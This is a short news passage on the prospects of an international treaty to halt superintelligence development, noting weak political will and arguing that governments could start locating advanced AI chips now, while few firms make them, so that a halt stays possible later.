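Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today. A member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called in November for a ban on superintelligence, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A treaty may also stop being an option while governments wait. Counting chips is practical because only a few companies make the best ones, and it will become harder as more companies learn to make them. A government that is undecided about a halt could start locating the chips now so that it can still choose one later.
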